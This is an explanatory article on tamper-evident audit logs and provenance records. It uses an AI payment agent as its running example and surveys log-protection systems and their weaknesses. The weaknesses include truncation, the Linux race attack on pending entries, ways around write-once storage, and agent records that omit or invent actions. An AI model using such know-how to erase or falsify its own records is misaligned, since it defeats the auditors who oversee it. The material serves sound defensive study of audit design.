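# Tamper-Evident Provenance and Audit Logs: How They Hold Up When Trusted Parties Are Compromised

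## What provenance records and audit logs promise, and who attacks them

A provenance record states where a piece of content came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards. It might name the camera that took a photograph and the software that cropped it, or the company that built a computer program. An audit log is a time-ordered record of what a system or its users did, kept for later inspection. The law requires much of this record-keeping. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that the US had more than 10,000 regulations on storing and managing data, and that many of the logging systems then in use had little security.

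People consult provenance records and audit logs mostly after something has gone wrong, and by then somebody may have a reason to alter them. Often the party best placed to do so is one that everybody trusted, such as the machine's administrator, the company that runs the log, or the holder of a signing key. A tamper-evident record is designed so that any change leaves a discrepancy that a checker can find.

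Suppose a firm lets an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose its actions, pay its suppliers. In March the agent pays a printer €4,800. The agent's machine writes an entry with the time, account number, amount and a manager's signed approval, then signs it and sends it to a log that an outside vendor runs. Six months later, an auditor reads the entry and has four questions. Did the log capture every payment the agent made (completeness)? Has anyone changed this entry since the machine wrote it (integrity)? Do the auditor, the bank and the tax office all see the same log (consistency)? Did the manager really approve this payment to this printer, and did the printer do the work (truth)?

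The same questions apply to a signed news photograph. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that publishes a standard for signed provenance data, describes a photojournalist whose camera attaches such data to a picture and whose editing software adds to it. A newspaper reader might ask whether the provenance data includes every edit, whether anyone has altered it, whether other readers get the same data, and whether the event in the picture took place.

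Cryptography can settle integrity and consistency, given some conditions. It helps with completeness. It has no way of settling truth.

### Hashes, keys and certificates

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value. The same input always gives the same value, and with a good function nobody can find two different inputs with the same value. The function uses no secret, so anyone can compute it.

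A hash chain uses this to link the entries in a log. The value stored with each entry depends on that entry and on the value before it. Crosby and Wallach write this as C<sub>i</sub> = H(C<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ X<sub>i</sub>), where H is the hash function, X<sub>i</sub> is the new entry and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. A toy version that can be worked by hand multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the amount of the payment, and keeps the last three digits. In this example, the chain starts from zero and records payments of €120, €4,800 and €75, and then someone changes the middle one to €480.

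| Entry | Original amount | Chain value | Amount after the edit | Chain value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 4,800 | 640 | 480 | 320 |
| 3 | 75 | 555 | 75 | 315 |

An auditor who recorded the final value, 555, in March will compute 315 in September and know that something in the log has changed. The toy function is weak because a payment of €5,800 in the middle would also give 640, and nobody would notice the change. Real hash functions are designed to make such a substitute infeasible to find.

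Detecting the change here depends mostly on the auditor's note. Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute every value in it, and the chain 120, 320, 315 is internally consistent. Zhao (2026) writes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that successful verification of a chain "cannot rule out a rewritten chain" unless an independent party holds an earlier value to compare it with.

Another way to stop a forger from recomputing is to require a secret key. A message authentication code is a short tag computed from the data and a secret key, which a reader with the same key checks by recomputing it. Someone who alters the data without the key cannot produce a valid tag. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so tags cannot settle a dispute between two parties who share the key. They also don't protect against the party that computes them. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized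 Agents*, makes this objection to a scheme in which the software running an agent tags its own receipts, because a dishonest operator controls that software and can have it authenticate anything.

A digital signature is made with a private key and checked with a matching public key, which the signer can give to everyone. The public key can't be used to sign, so the auditor can verify the manager's approval without being able to forge one. A valid signature shows only that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, so a thief who has the key can produce signatures as valid as the owner's.

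A public key is a long number, and the auditor still has to learn whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a named person, organisation or device. Certificate authorities issue certificates, and checking software comes with a list of the authorities it accepts. These authorities are companies, governments and the occasional non-profit. The explainer *Certificate Transparency* describes bad certificates as fairly common. An authority can make a mistake, be compromised by an attacker or be malicious. Even an authority that does everything right can give a website's certificate to a rogue insider, or to someone who has hijacked the internet routes leading to the site. So a certificate moves the auditor's trust from the signer to the authority without removing the need for it.

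### What the cryptography can settle

Integrity is the strongest of these guarantees. An altered entry fails the check if the auditor holds an old hash value or the attacker lacks the signing key. This relies only on the standard assumptions that nobody can forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash.

Readers cannot confirm by calculation alone that they were all shown the same log, because each sees only one copy. The vendor that runs the log could sign one history for the bank and another for the auditor, and each would verify. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) call this equivocation in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). If the readers compare their copies, two conflicting statements signed with the same key are proof against the key's owner. Log designers mostly use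 Merkle trees, which are trees of hashes whose single top value fixes every entry below it, so that this comparison takes little work.

The difficulty with completeness is logical, so a better hash function doesn't help. Zhao explains it with two possible histories, adapted here to payments. In the first, the agent made three payments and a manager approved each. In the second, the agent also made a fourth payment, without approval, and never logged it. The log is identical in both, including the signatures, so any rule that reads only this log and concludes that every payment was approved will be wrong in the second history.

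A second writer, who independently records the same events, can reveal what a log omits. Financial auditors have long separated occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded), and they test completeness by tracing items from outside sources into the books. In a teaching example Zhao constructed, an agent's signed and chained log verifies and lists three emails, but the mail gateway, which other people run, shows four. For the payment, the natural second writer is the bank. Cryptography makes the bank's statement hard to alter and easy to attribute, but someone must have arranged for the statement to exist.

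Such gaps arise even without an attacker. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents' records with a ledger kept outside the agents' own software. In one set of 28 runs, the widely used SWE-agent, run exactly as released, saved records that lacked actions the model had requested on 19 runs, yet each record looked complete and orderly.

According to the IETF standard, registering a statement in a log proves only that its issuer produced it, and issuers can make false statements deliberately or by accident. C2PA likewise says that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". For example, a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a television screen.

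Dai and colleagues gave an agent's software a hash chain over its own record, then made the software write false entries. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 more it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, which is correct behavior, because a hash chain protects an entry only from the moment it is written. The result is a warning mainly for people who assume that a verified record is true.

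### Five attackers

Calling a record secure means little without saying which attacker it is secure against. Most of what follows needs only five types of attacker, which differ in what they can read, write and sign.

| Attacker | Can read | Can write | Can sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | Stored copies of the record | Those copies | Nothing |
| Intruder | Everything on the recording machine, including its keys | All entries from the break-in onwards, and any older ones still stored there | Anything, with the machine's keys |
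| Dishonest operator | Everything that reaches the log | The log itself, including which entries to drop and which version to show to whom | Statements about the log, but not entries in other people's names |
| Rogue signer | Whatever an ordinary participant can | New records that it submits | Anything, with one trusted key |
| Colluding parties | All that the members can read | All that the members can write | Anything, with any member's key |

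Suppose an editor changes €4,800 to €480 in an archived entry. An old hash value that the editor cannot reach exposes the change, as does a signature on the entry. Deletion is harder to catch when the record travels with the content. If an editor strips the provenance data from a news photograph, an ordinary photograph remains, and C2PA states that its technology does not protect against complete removal.

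The intruder has taken over the agent's machine. It makes the agent pay the intruder's account, then writes a log entry that names the printer instead and signs it with the machine's real key. That entry will pass every check. A log design can still protect the entries the machine wrote before the break-in. This property, called forward integrity, means that an intruder cannot change earlier entries without detection, though it can forge or change later ones.

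The dishonest operator is the vendor that runs the log. It shows the bank a log that contains the payment and the auditor one that does not. Crosby and Wallach designed their system to counter this attacker, a completely untrusted logger who alone builds and signs the log.

The rogue signer can sign as the manager. It may have stolen the manager's key or persuaded a certificate authority to certify a new one in the manager's name, or it may be the manager. It signs an approval for a payment that the firm does not owe. The signature is valid, the hash chain is intact and every reader sees the same entry. In the photograph example, it puts a camera's signature on a picture that no camera took. This attacker is hard to fit into a threat model because so much of the system's security depends on its absence. C2PA assumes that attackers have no access to private keys, though they may try to get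 it, but also lists a stolen key as a threat. Shostack + Friends Blog's *C2PA Threat Modeling* pointed out that this threat violates the assumption. The criticism is fair, but listing the stolen key is better than leaving it out, since anyone who relies on signatures will have to plan for one.

Colluding parties combine these powers. If the people who run the agent, the vendor that runs the log and the manager all deny that the payment happened, the bank's records are the only remaining evidence against them, and if the bank joins in there is none. Every design depends on someone staying honest. Figuera proposes that the services an agent calls sign receipts for what they observed, and assumes that at least one of those services is honest. Crosby and Wallach's design needs one incorruptible auditor. When a vendor describes a log as tamper-proof, a good question is who has to stay honest for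 that to be true.

The simple hash chain does poorly by this standard. It withstands the editor if someone keeps a chain value out of the editor's reach, but on its own it withstands none of the other four attackers.

### Detecting tampering, preventing it, and refusing to act

A tamper-resistant log prevents changes or makes them very difficult, while a tamper-evident log makes them detectable. Crosby and Wallach thought tamper resistance might be impossible against insiders with high-level access, and they called it impractical to stop a dishonest logger from altering or destroying records in its own custody. Their design aims only to detect tampering. Recovering records that the logger destroys is a separate task, which copies kept elsewhere can help with.

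Crosby and Wallach write, "If the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected". In their design, the logger publishes a signed commitment after every new entry, a short value that fixes the whole log up to that point. If whoever controls the logger knows that nobody will audit a particular commitment, they can falsify the events under it without being detected, and the log is by definition no longer tamper-evident. Tamper evidence therefore depends on regular auditing as well as on the log's design.

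Crosby and Wallach allow auditors to check commitments at random instead of checking them all, arguing that a logger that tampers regularly will almost certainly get caught eventually. Random audits are much less likely to catch a logger that tampers rarely. If an auditor checks one commitment in twenty, a logger that falsifies fifty has about an 8% chance (0.95<sup>50</sup>) of escaping detection, while a logger that falsifies only one has a 95% chance. A single false commitment may be enough if it covers the largest payment of the year.

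Even a log that auditors check promptly only records what has already happened. It can show that the agent paid the wrong account, but the money may already be gone. Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide for people who design public logs, says that such a log normally acts "as an observatory, not as a police officer", and recommends accepting some technically invalid entries so that others can see them and trace them to their source. The standard by Birkholz and colleagues likewise promises to hold dishonest issuers accountable, but doesn't promise to stop them. Accountability deters people who have a reputation to lose, but it probably does much less to deter a thief with a stolen key.

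A record becomes an enforceable control when some component refuses to act without it. For example, the bank could decline any transfer that arrives without a valid approval for that exact amount and account. Zhao suggests doing the same for the email agent by having the gateway check for a person's approval before it delivers the message. At present, an auditor looks for that approval months later. But with the earlier check, a lost approval would delay a payment that the firm owes. The check also wouldn't stop a rogue signer, whose forged approval would satisfy the bank as easily as it satisfies the auditor.

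## Protecting a log on a machine the attacker will take over

An intruder who takes over a logging machine gets both the log file and the key that authenticates it, and has a reason to edit the entries that show how they got in. Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) report in *HARDLOG* that forensic analysts found evidence of log tampering in 72% of attack investigations.

The standard approach is to assume that the break-in will happen and limit what it exposes. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) considers a machine that writes a log and only occasionally contacts a trusted machine, which checks it. The goal is to prevent anyone who takes over the first machine from reading the entries already in the log, or from changing or deleting them without the trusted machine detecting it. Examples include an electronic wallet that a bank inspects from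 time to time and a digital camera that somebody later reverse-engineers. If the two machines always had a fast and reliable connection, the problem wouldn't arise, because the first could send every entry away immediately.

The cryptographers Bellare and Yee gave forward integrity a formal definition and a general construction, which most later systems follow.

### A new key for every entry

The logging machine and the auditor start with a shared secret key, K<sub>1</sub>. For each entry, the machine then does three things:

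1. It computes a message authentication code, or tag, for entry i with the key K<sub>i</sub>, and stores the tag with the entry.
2. It hashes the key to get the next one: K<sub>i+1</sub> = H(K<sub>i</sub>).
3. It erases K<sub>i</sub>.

The hash function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The auditor, who kept K<sub>1</sub>, can compute every later key and check every tag. An intruder who takes over the machine when it holds K<sub>4</sub> can compute K<sub>5</sub> and K<sub>6</sub>, but cannot recover K<sub>3</sub>.

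Schneier and Kelsey also put the entries in a hash chain and tag the chain's value, so one correct tag authenticates everything before it. They derive a separate encryption key from each K<sub>i</sub>, which keeps the old entries secret as well. Bellare and Yee change the key only once per time interval. Hoang, Wu and Yuan explain in *Faster Yet Safer* (2022) that this is risky because an intruder who breaks in partway through an interval gets the key to the entries that recorded the break-in. Newer systems use each key for only one entry.

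Suppose the machine that pays a firm's suppliers records five events, and an intruder gains full control after the third.

| Entry | What really happened | Key | What the intruder can do to the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent pays €120 | K<sub>1</sub>, erased | Delete it, but not alter it undetected |
| 2 | The agent pays the printer €4,800 | K<sub>2</sub>, erased | Delete it, but not alter it undetected |
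| 3 | An unknown program gets administrator rights | K<sub>3</sub>, erased | Delete it, but not alter it undetected |
| 4 | The agent pays the intruder €9,000 | K<sub>4</sub>, in memory | Write anything, or nothing |
| 5 | The agent pays the intruder €9,000 again | K<sub>5</sub>, computed from K<sub>4</sub> | Write anything, or nothing |

To make entry 3 record a routine software update, the intruder would need a tag made with K<sub>3</sub>, which no longer exists on the machine. Swapping entries 1 and 2 also fails, because the auditor checks each position with its own key. But the intruder can write in entry 4 that the €9,000 went to the printer, compute a correct tag with K<sub>4</sub>, and pass the auditor's check.

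All of this depends on the machine erasing each key in time. Schneier and Kelsey note that an intruder who takes over after the machine writes an entry, but before it replaces the key, can still forge that entry. The compiler, which translates the program into machine code, may also remove an instruction to overwrite the key with zeros because the zeros have no apparent use. Hoang and colleagues avoid this by writing each new key over the old one.

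These tags protect every entry against the editor, who has no keys, but they protect only entries written before the break-in against the intruder. As with any shared-key tag, an auditor or outside vendor who can check the log can also forge it, and so can an intruder who colludes with them. A dishonest operator who owns the machine could copy K<sub>1</sub> on the first day. The scheme doesn't address the rogue signer, because the machine logs and tags a forged approval like any other.

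### Deleting the newest entries

The intruder can't rewrite entry 3, but it can carry out a truncation attack by deleting the entry and its tag and ending the log at entry 2. Entries 1 and 2 still verify, so the log looks as if the machine recorded nothing after them.

An auditor may still detect a truncation later. If the machine starts logging again, its next entry will be third in the file but have a tag made with K<sub>4</sub> or a later key, so the auditor's check with K<sub>3</sub> will fail. An administrator can expose a truncation by having the machine sign a known message just before each audit. Schneier and Kelsey have the machine write a closing entry at the end of each log and then erase the last key. An intruder who shortens a closed log would have to forge a closing entry at the earlier position, but lacks the key for it.

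Hoang and colleagues built a system, QuickLog2, that detects truncation without these additions. The machine keeps a single running tag for the whole log. It merges each new entry's tag into the running tag and then erases the individual one. QuickLog2 merges tags with XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Adding the tags and keeping the last three digits works in a similar way and is easier to do by hand:

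| Entry | Its own tag (erased after merging) | Running tag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 412 |
| 2 | 905 | 317 |
| 3 | 233 | 550 |

When the intruder arrives, it finds the running tag 550 and the key K<sub>4</sub>. To pass off a log with only the first two entries, it would have to present the running tag 317. Getting 317 from 550 requires subtracting entry 3's tag, but the machine has erased that tag, and recomputing it requires K<sub>3</sub>, which the intruder doesn't have. A guess would have a one in a thousand chance of being right, and the intruder couldn't test it before the auditor did. QuickLog2's running tag has 128 bits, so a guess would have almost no chance of being right.

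XOR would have been unsafe in older designs where several entries shared a key. It gives the same result in any order, so an intruder could have reordered those entries without changing the running tag. When every entry has its own key, moving an entry changes its tag. Hoang and colleagues proved that forging a QuickLog2 log with up to 2<sup>30</sup> entries between audits would take on the order of 2<sup>96</sup> computations. The proof treats AES, the cipher QuickLog2 uses to make its tags, as an ideal random permutation.

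### Entries that are not yet protected

Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020) showed in *Logging to the Danger Zone* that a Linux log entry stays unprotected for 25 to 250 milliseconds (ms). Until then, designers of secure logs had assumed that an entry was protected as soon as its event happened. A program that wants to open a file or contact another computer asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, through a system call. The kernel creates a log entry and puts it in a queue, and a separate program outside the kernel later takes the entry out and secures it.

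Log entries wait in a queue before the machine protects them with a key. An attacker who gains administrator rights during this delay can remove the entries about its own attack. Key evolution doesn't help, because no key has yet been applied to those entries. The delay grows with the load on the machine, so an attacker can extend it by causing a burst of events. Paccagnella and colleagues demonstrated this race attack with a complete intrusion, from remote access to log tampering, that produced 176 log entries. According to Hoang and colleagues, the attack broke every secure logging system for Linux that existed at the time.

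Paccagnella and colleagues' own defence, KennyLoggings, moves the tagging into the kernel, where each entry is tagged before it joins the queue. By the time the attacker has administrator rights, the keys for the entries that describe the attack are therefore gone. Tagging adds about 340 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) per entry. The delay is longer on busy machines because program threads have to take turns in the part of the kernel that does the tagging. In a test that read one byte at a time, the added delay rose from 20.3% to 47.9% as the number of threads increased.

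Hoang and colleagues found other weaknesses in KennyLoggings. It saves time by preparing 200,000 keys in advance, but this leaves 3.2 MB of secrets in memory that an attacker could try to extract, while QuickLog2 keeps 48 bytes. KennyLoggings also uses the same string to tag an entry and to derive the next key, so the claim that it inherits Bellare and Yee's security proof is invalid. This is a gap in the proof, not a known attack, and a different proof is possible under stronger assumptions about the hash function. QuickLog2 avoids the gap by deriving the tagging keys from a separate secret state.

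QuickLog2 is also faster than KennyLoggings. It signs a 256-byte entry in 205 nanoseconds instead of 362, and an auditor can verify one in 73 nanoseconds instead of 529.

### Moving entries out of the intruder's reach

An intruder can still delete entries that the kernel has signed. The auditor will learn that entries are missing but not what they contained, so an investigator may still be unable to find out how the intruder got in. Ahmad and colleagues also note that tamper-evident logs give false alarms. If a machine crashes, it can lose entries or tags that were still in memory, and the check then fails just as it would after an attack.

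Ahmad and colleagues built HardLog, which sends log entries to a small separate computer, connected by USB in their prototype. The logging machine can add entries to this audit device but can't change or delete them. An administrator can retrieve or delete entries remotely through an encrypted connection that ends inside the device. Write-once disks and remote servers also put entries out of the attacker's reach, but Ahmad and colleagues found them too slow or too awkward for this job.

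Ideally, the machine would send every entry to the device before letting the event happen. But storage devices handle small messages inefficiently. Ahmad and colleagues measured throughput up to 78 times higher with 1 MB messages than with 512-byte ones, and a modern machine can produce hundreds of thousands of entries a second. HardLog therefore delays only critical events, such as starting a program or changing a user's permissions, until the device confirms that it has received all outstanding entries. Logging thus acts as a modest control, because a program can't start until its log entry is safe, though nobody checks whether it should start.

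Other events, such as reading a file, go ahead at once, and their entries reach the device within 15 ms. The longest delay is about twice the time needed to send a full batch, because an entry can just miss one batch and have to wait for the next. When the device is almost full, the machine blocks any program whose actions would need logging. This protects the record, but an administrator who forgets to empty the device can stop work on the machine.

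Ahmad and colleagues considered 15 ms short enough because the best published attack took much longer. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*. On their machine, even a naive attack needed only about 5 ms to load code into the kernel and overwrite a known location in memory. They timed the overwriting step and did not report a full attack on a HardLog machine, so the result shows that the window is long enough to exploit, but not how many entries an attacker would remove. Even so, the safety margin disappeared in less than a year and a half, so it is unwise to rely on it.

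Gandhi and colleagues built OmniLog, which isolates log entries from the operating system on the same computer. It uses processor features to run a small monitor with more privileges than the operating system. The monitor keeps a region of memory that the operating system cannot access, and OmniLog copies each entry there before the logged event can proceed. Copying to memory avoids the fixed overhead of contacting a storage device, and OmniLog saves the entries to protected storage later. The log is safe from an intruder who controls the operating system, as long as the monitor and the processor work as intended.

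| System | When it protects an entry | Can the intruder delete the entry afterwards? | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| KennyLoggings | Before the entry joins the queue | Yes, though a later check can reveal it | 8–11% on log-intensive programs |
| QuickLog2 | Before the entry joins the queue | Yes, but the running tag reveals it | 4.4–5.9% on server programs |
| HardLog | Before critical events, otherwise within 15 ms | No | 6.3% on average |
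| OmniLog | Before every event | No | 3.2% (Arm) and 3.6% (x86) on average |

The teams used different machines and programs, so the slowdowns are only roughly comparable.

### Attacks that leave no entries

A logging system can only protect the entries it creates, and administrators usually configure it to record a small selection of events to save time and space. Gandhi and colleagues collected 164 published programs that exploit flaws in the Linux kernel, extracted the system calls each one makes, and compared them with seven sets of logging rules. The rules came from five security standards, a Microsoft product and earlier academic papers.

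The best set, which came from the academic papers, covered an average of 15.4% of an exploit's system calls. Five of the seven sets recorded nothing for more than 40% of the exploits, and the worst recorded nothing for 122 of the 164. The exploits were demonstrations, written without trying to evade logging.

The 15.4% figure may make the rules look worse than they are, because one revealing entry might be enough for an investigator. An exploit that leaves no entries is a more serious problem. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that a machine should log all system calls, since the exploits used 146 different ones. With Linux's standard audit software, logging everything added up to 261% overhead to one widely used program, which explains why few administrators do it. OmniLog's figures in the table above are for logging all system calls.

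### Finding the undamaged part of a log

KennyLoggings stores a tag for every entry, which helps to locate a change but takes up space. QuickLog2 keeps a single tag, which shows only that something in the log is wrong. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a compromise that keeps a running tag and occasionally saves a copy of it to the log.

A saved copy of the running tag would normally help an intruder remove later entries. In the worked example, if the machine had saved the tag 317 after entry 2, the intruder could delete entry 3 and put 317 back. Nitro therefore encrypts each saved tag with a one-time mask. It uses the current secret state to derive the mask, the next key and the next state, then overwrites the current state so that an intruder who arrives later cannot reconstruct the mask.

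Zhao and colleagues define security as a game. The adversary chooses the first q entries of a log, then receives the running tag, an encrypted tag for every entry, and the machine's key and state after the last entry. It wins if it produces a log that changes or omits any of those q entries, along with a running tag that the auditor accepts. The adversary always wins against KennyLoggings, because it can keep only the first few entries and present the tag of the last one kept, which is stored unencrypted. Zhao and colleagues proved that the adversary has almost no chance against Nitro's scheme unless it can break the underlying authentication code.

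Their definition also lets the auditor work out how much of a damaged log is still usable. Suppose Nitro saves an encrypted tag after every thousand entries, and an intruder alters entry 5,400. When the auditor recomputes the tags, those for entries 1,000 to 5,000 match, but the one for 6,000 does not. Of the first 5,000 entries, those logged before the break-in are intact, and the auditor can't rely on any entry after 5,000. Saving tags more often narrows the gap between the last verified entry and the altered one, but adds overhead.

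Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro on two attacks, running each experiment 20 times. In the one based on the race attack, they simulated truncation by keeping only a random number of its first 25 entries. Nitro detected the tampering and identified the unmodified entries every time. It saved a tag after every entry in these tests, so the results show its precision at the finest setting.

Nitro is also much easier to install than KennyLoggings or QuickLog2, which require a modified kernel. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets administrators load small, automatically checked programs into a running kernel. Each processor core has its own key and running tag, so the cores don't have to wait for each other. A 36-core machine therefore keeps about 1.2 KB of secrets.

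Zhao and colleagues measure throughput by extra processor time, not entries per second. In their experiments, QuickLog2 added between 15.9% and 895.1% to processor time. These figures are far worse than the ones its designers, Hoang and colleagues, published, probably because the workloads differed. Hoang and colleagues' server tests sent requests one at a time, while Zhao and colleagues' stress tests ran up to 16 threads. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro improved on earlier systems by a factor of 10 to 25 in the stress tests and 2 to 10 with ordinary applications.

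An overloaded logger also drops entries. Zhao and colleagues measured this loss in seven stress tests with 16 threads. They included eAudit, a fast logger with no cryptographic protection, and a version of eAudit that they had modified to use Nitro's signing scheme.

| Logger | Smallest loss in any test | Largest loss in any test |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 30.9% | 98.0% |
| eAudit with signing added | 9.8% | 52.1% |
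| eAudit | 0% | 4.9% |
| Nitro | 0% | 2.2% |

The eAudit results are a good reason to design the logging and the cryptography together, since adding signatures to a fast logger made it lose up to half of its entries. Even a small loss can matter, because if the machine drops an entry after merging its tag, the running tag will no longer match and the auditor may mistake an overload for an attack.

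Nitro can't stop an intruder from wiping the whole log, so Zhao and colleagues recommend combining it with storage the intruder can't rewrite, such as HardLog's device. Hoang and colleagues suggest the same for QuickLog2. In a combined system, an intruder who won the 15 ms race could still delete the last few entries, but the auditor would know they were missing.

### Entries written after the break-in

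None of these systems can make a machine write truthful entries once an intruder controls it. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that the machine "will write to the log whatever the attacker wants it to write". Ahmad and colleagues disregard all later entries as untrustworthy, and Gandhi and colleagues call them worthless. HardLog's device would store the false entry about the €9,000 as reliably as the true one about the €4,800.

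The auditor therefore has to know when the break-in happened, but the tags don't show this because they are equally valid before and after it. In the worked example, entry 3 shows the date. If the firm's logging rules had not covered the event in entry 3, the log would contain four payments with correct tags, and the auditor could not tell from the log that only the first two were reliable.

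## Trusted record keepers, write-once storage and secure hardware

A firm that doesn't trust its own machines to keep their logs can send the entries to someone else. In the simplest design, the agent's machine sends each payment entry to an outside vendor, which stores it in an ordinary database and gives the auditor a copy on request. The auditor trusts the vendor instead of checking hashes, because the vendor has no stake in the payment and could lose customers or a lawsuit if it lied.

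This design has advantages. The vendor's staff already know how to run a database with passwords and backups. They can let the auditor read the payments while hiding the suppliers' account numbers. If a court orders the firm to erase somebody's data, the vendor can erase it, whereas removing an entry from a hash chain looks just like tampering. If a record is wrong, one company is accountable for it. This design may be enough for a firm that mainly worries about its own staff.

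| Attacker | What a trusted keeper does against it |
|---|---|
| Editor | Blocks it with access controls, and holds a master copy that exposes changes to other copies |
| Intruder | Preserves the entries that arrived before the break-in |
| Dishonest operator | Nothing, because the operator is the keeper |
| Rogue signer | Stores the forged approval, but can mark it as false once someone reports the stolen key |
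| Colluding parties | Preserves the record only if the keeper isn't one of them |

### Getting the entries to the keeper

When a machine sends log entries in batches, they are exposed to an intruder while they wait. In *The HitchHiker's Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report that the shortest such delay they found among earlier designs was HardLog's 15 ms. Gandhi and colleagues had timed only part of an attack that exploits this delay. Zhang and colleagues timed a full attack, from running a published kernel exploit to deleting the waiting entries, at about 12 ms, so a 15 ms delay could let an intruder erase every trace of the attack. They note that most kernel attacks may not be this fast.

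HitchHiker lets log entries gather in memory for 0.1 to 1 ms, then changes the permissions on that memory so that the operating system can't touch the entries before they are sent. In the most powerful attack its designers tried, at least 97% of the entries survived at the slowest setting, and the missing ones all concerned the attack's last step. HitchHiker slowed programs by 6% on average. In the same study, OmniLog, which protects each entry before the event goes ahead, slowed the database Redis by 52.6%, far more than the averages OmniLog's designers reported. A firm that relies on remote collection therefore probably needs some protection on the sending machine too, which complicates the design.

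### Write-once storage

Write-once storage accepts new data but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers this in its cloud storage service, S3. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two kinds of lock. In compliance mode, no user can delete a locked file or shorten its lock, not even the root user, who controls the customer's whole account. In governance mode, users with a special permission can do both. AWS's web console includes the override instruction by default, so a user with that permission can delete a locked file there without explicitly requesting the override.

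Customers can also place a legal hold, which has no end date, but anyone with the relevant permission can remove it.

Each lock covers one version of a file. An intruder with the firm's password can upload a new version under the same name, or add a marker that makes the file appear deleted. The locked original remains in storage, but an auditor who downloads only the latest version would read the intruder's.

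Compliance mode stops the editor, and it stops an intruder from destroying entries already in storage. There are still ways around it:

- **Closing the account.** AWS says that deleting the account is the only way to delete such a file early. Impossible Cloud, another storage provider, has the same rule. The evidence goes, along with everything else in the account, so the loss is at least hard to miss.
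- **Changing the clock.** The lock opens when the storage system's clock reaches the set date. AWS's customers don't control that clock, but a firm that runs its own write-once device might. Moving the clock forward by seven years would open a seven-year lock.
- **Changing the software.** The lock is a rule in the provider's own software, so it does little against a provider that is itself dishonest.

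Compliance mode also prevents lawful deletion. DoiT, a cloud consultancy, warns that an attacker could lock huge files, or material that is illegal to hold, inside a victim's account, and the victim could remove them only by closing the account. Governance mode avoids this by letting a trusted person override the lock, but that person could also use the override to cover something up. Because the storage system has no way to distinguish the two uses, the firm has to choose which risk to accept.

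### Ledger databases run by one company

A ledger database keeps every past version of its data and links the changes with hashes. The operator gives the customer a short value computed from the whole history so far. A customer who stores this value elsewhere can later detect any rewriting of that history. A ledger database therefore gives some protection against a dishonest operator, while an ordinary database gives none.

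AWS launched the Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) in 2019. *Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) (Retired)* (Bonso, 2025) describes it as a cryptographically verifiable transaction log with a central owner. AWS decided to close it in July 2024. The software developer Willison (2024) noticed the announcement in the product's release history and found no official announcement elsewhere. AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown* gives the closing date as 31 July 2025, so a customer who had to keep records for seven years could not have kept them in QLDB the whole time.

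AWS suggested moving to Aurora PostgreSQL, a more conventional database. Vanhove (2024), in *Moving from Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) to ledger in Azure SQL*, objected that Aurora offers detailed audit logs but no cryptographic verification. Vanhove works for Microsoft, which sells a competing ledger, but the objection matters for old records. A customer who saved a hash value from QLDB in 2022 can use it today only if they also exported the history it covers and have a program that can recompute the hashes.

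### Timestamp authorities

A timestamp authority does a much smaller job than a record keeper. It signs a hash together with the time it received it, and need not store anything else for the customer. Suppose the firm wants to show when its manager approved the €4,800 payment:

1. The firm computes the hash of the signed approval and sends only the hash to the authority.
2. The authority adds the time from its own clock.
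3. It signs the hash and the time together and returns the result, which the firm stores with the approval.

An auditor later hashes the approval, checks that the result matches the hash in the timestamp, and verifies the authority's signature. If the authority was honest and its key is still safe, this proves that the approval existed by the stated time, though it might be much older. The timestamp doesn't show who wrote the approval or whether it is true. The firm could also have obtained timestamps for two contradictory approvals and kept the more convenient one.

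Timestamps are most useful against the rogue signer. Someone who steals the manager's key in September can sign an approval and date it March, but can't get a timestamp from March. Neither an editor nor an intruder can alter a timestamped entry without changing its hash, but an intruder can get valid timestamps for false entries it writes later.

A compromised authority can put any date on any document, and so can a thief who has copied its key, even years later. A thief who also has the manager's key can forge a complete approval dated last March. The authority can't make an existing timestamp fit a different document, because that would require two documents with the same hash. It also can't read the documents, since it receives only their hashes. If a firm gets timestamps from two unrelated authorities, a forger has to compromise both.

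### Secure processors and attestation

A record keeper can break any rule it enforces on itself. Secure processors are meant to limit this by running the record-keeping program in a trusted execution environment, an area of encrypted memory that the machine's operating system can't read or change. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes the aim of confidential computing as protecting data and computation even from attackers with full control.

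Attestation gives readers evidence that the vendor uses such an environment. The processor hashes the program as it loads, then signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The auditor compares this hash with the hash of the published logging program. If the published program has no function for rewriting entries, and the log's signing key never leaves the protected memory, the vendor can't sign an altered history. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (2025) applies the idea to witnesses, independent parties that check that a log has only grown and countersign its current state.

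The vendor can still switch the machine off or withhold entries from it. The vendor may also be able to restart the program from an old saved state, unless the program can recognise stale data.

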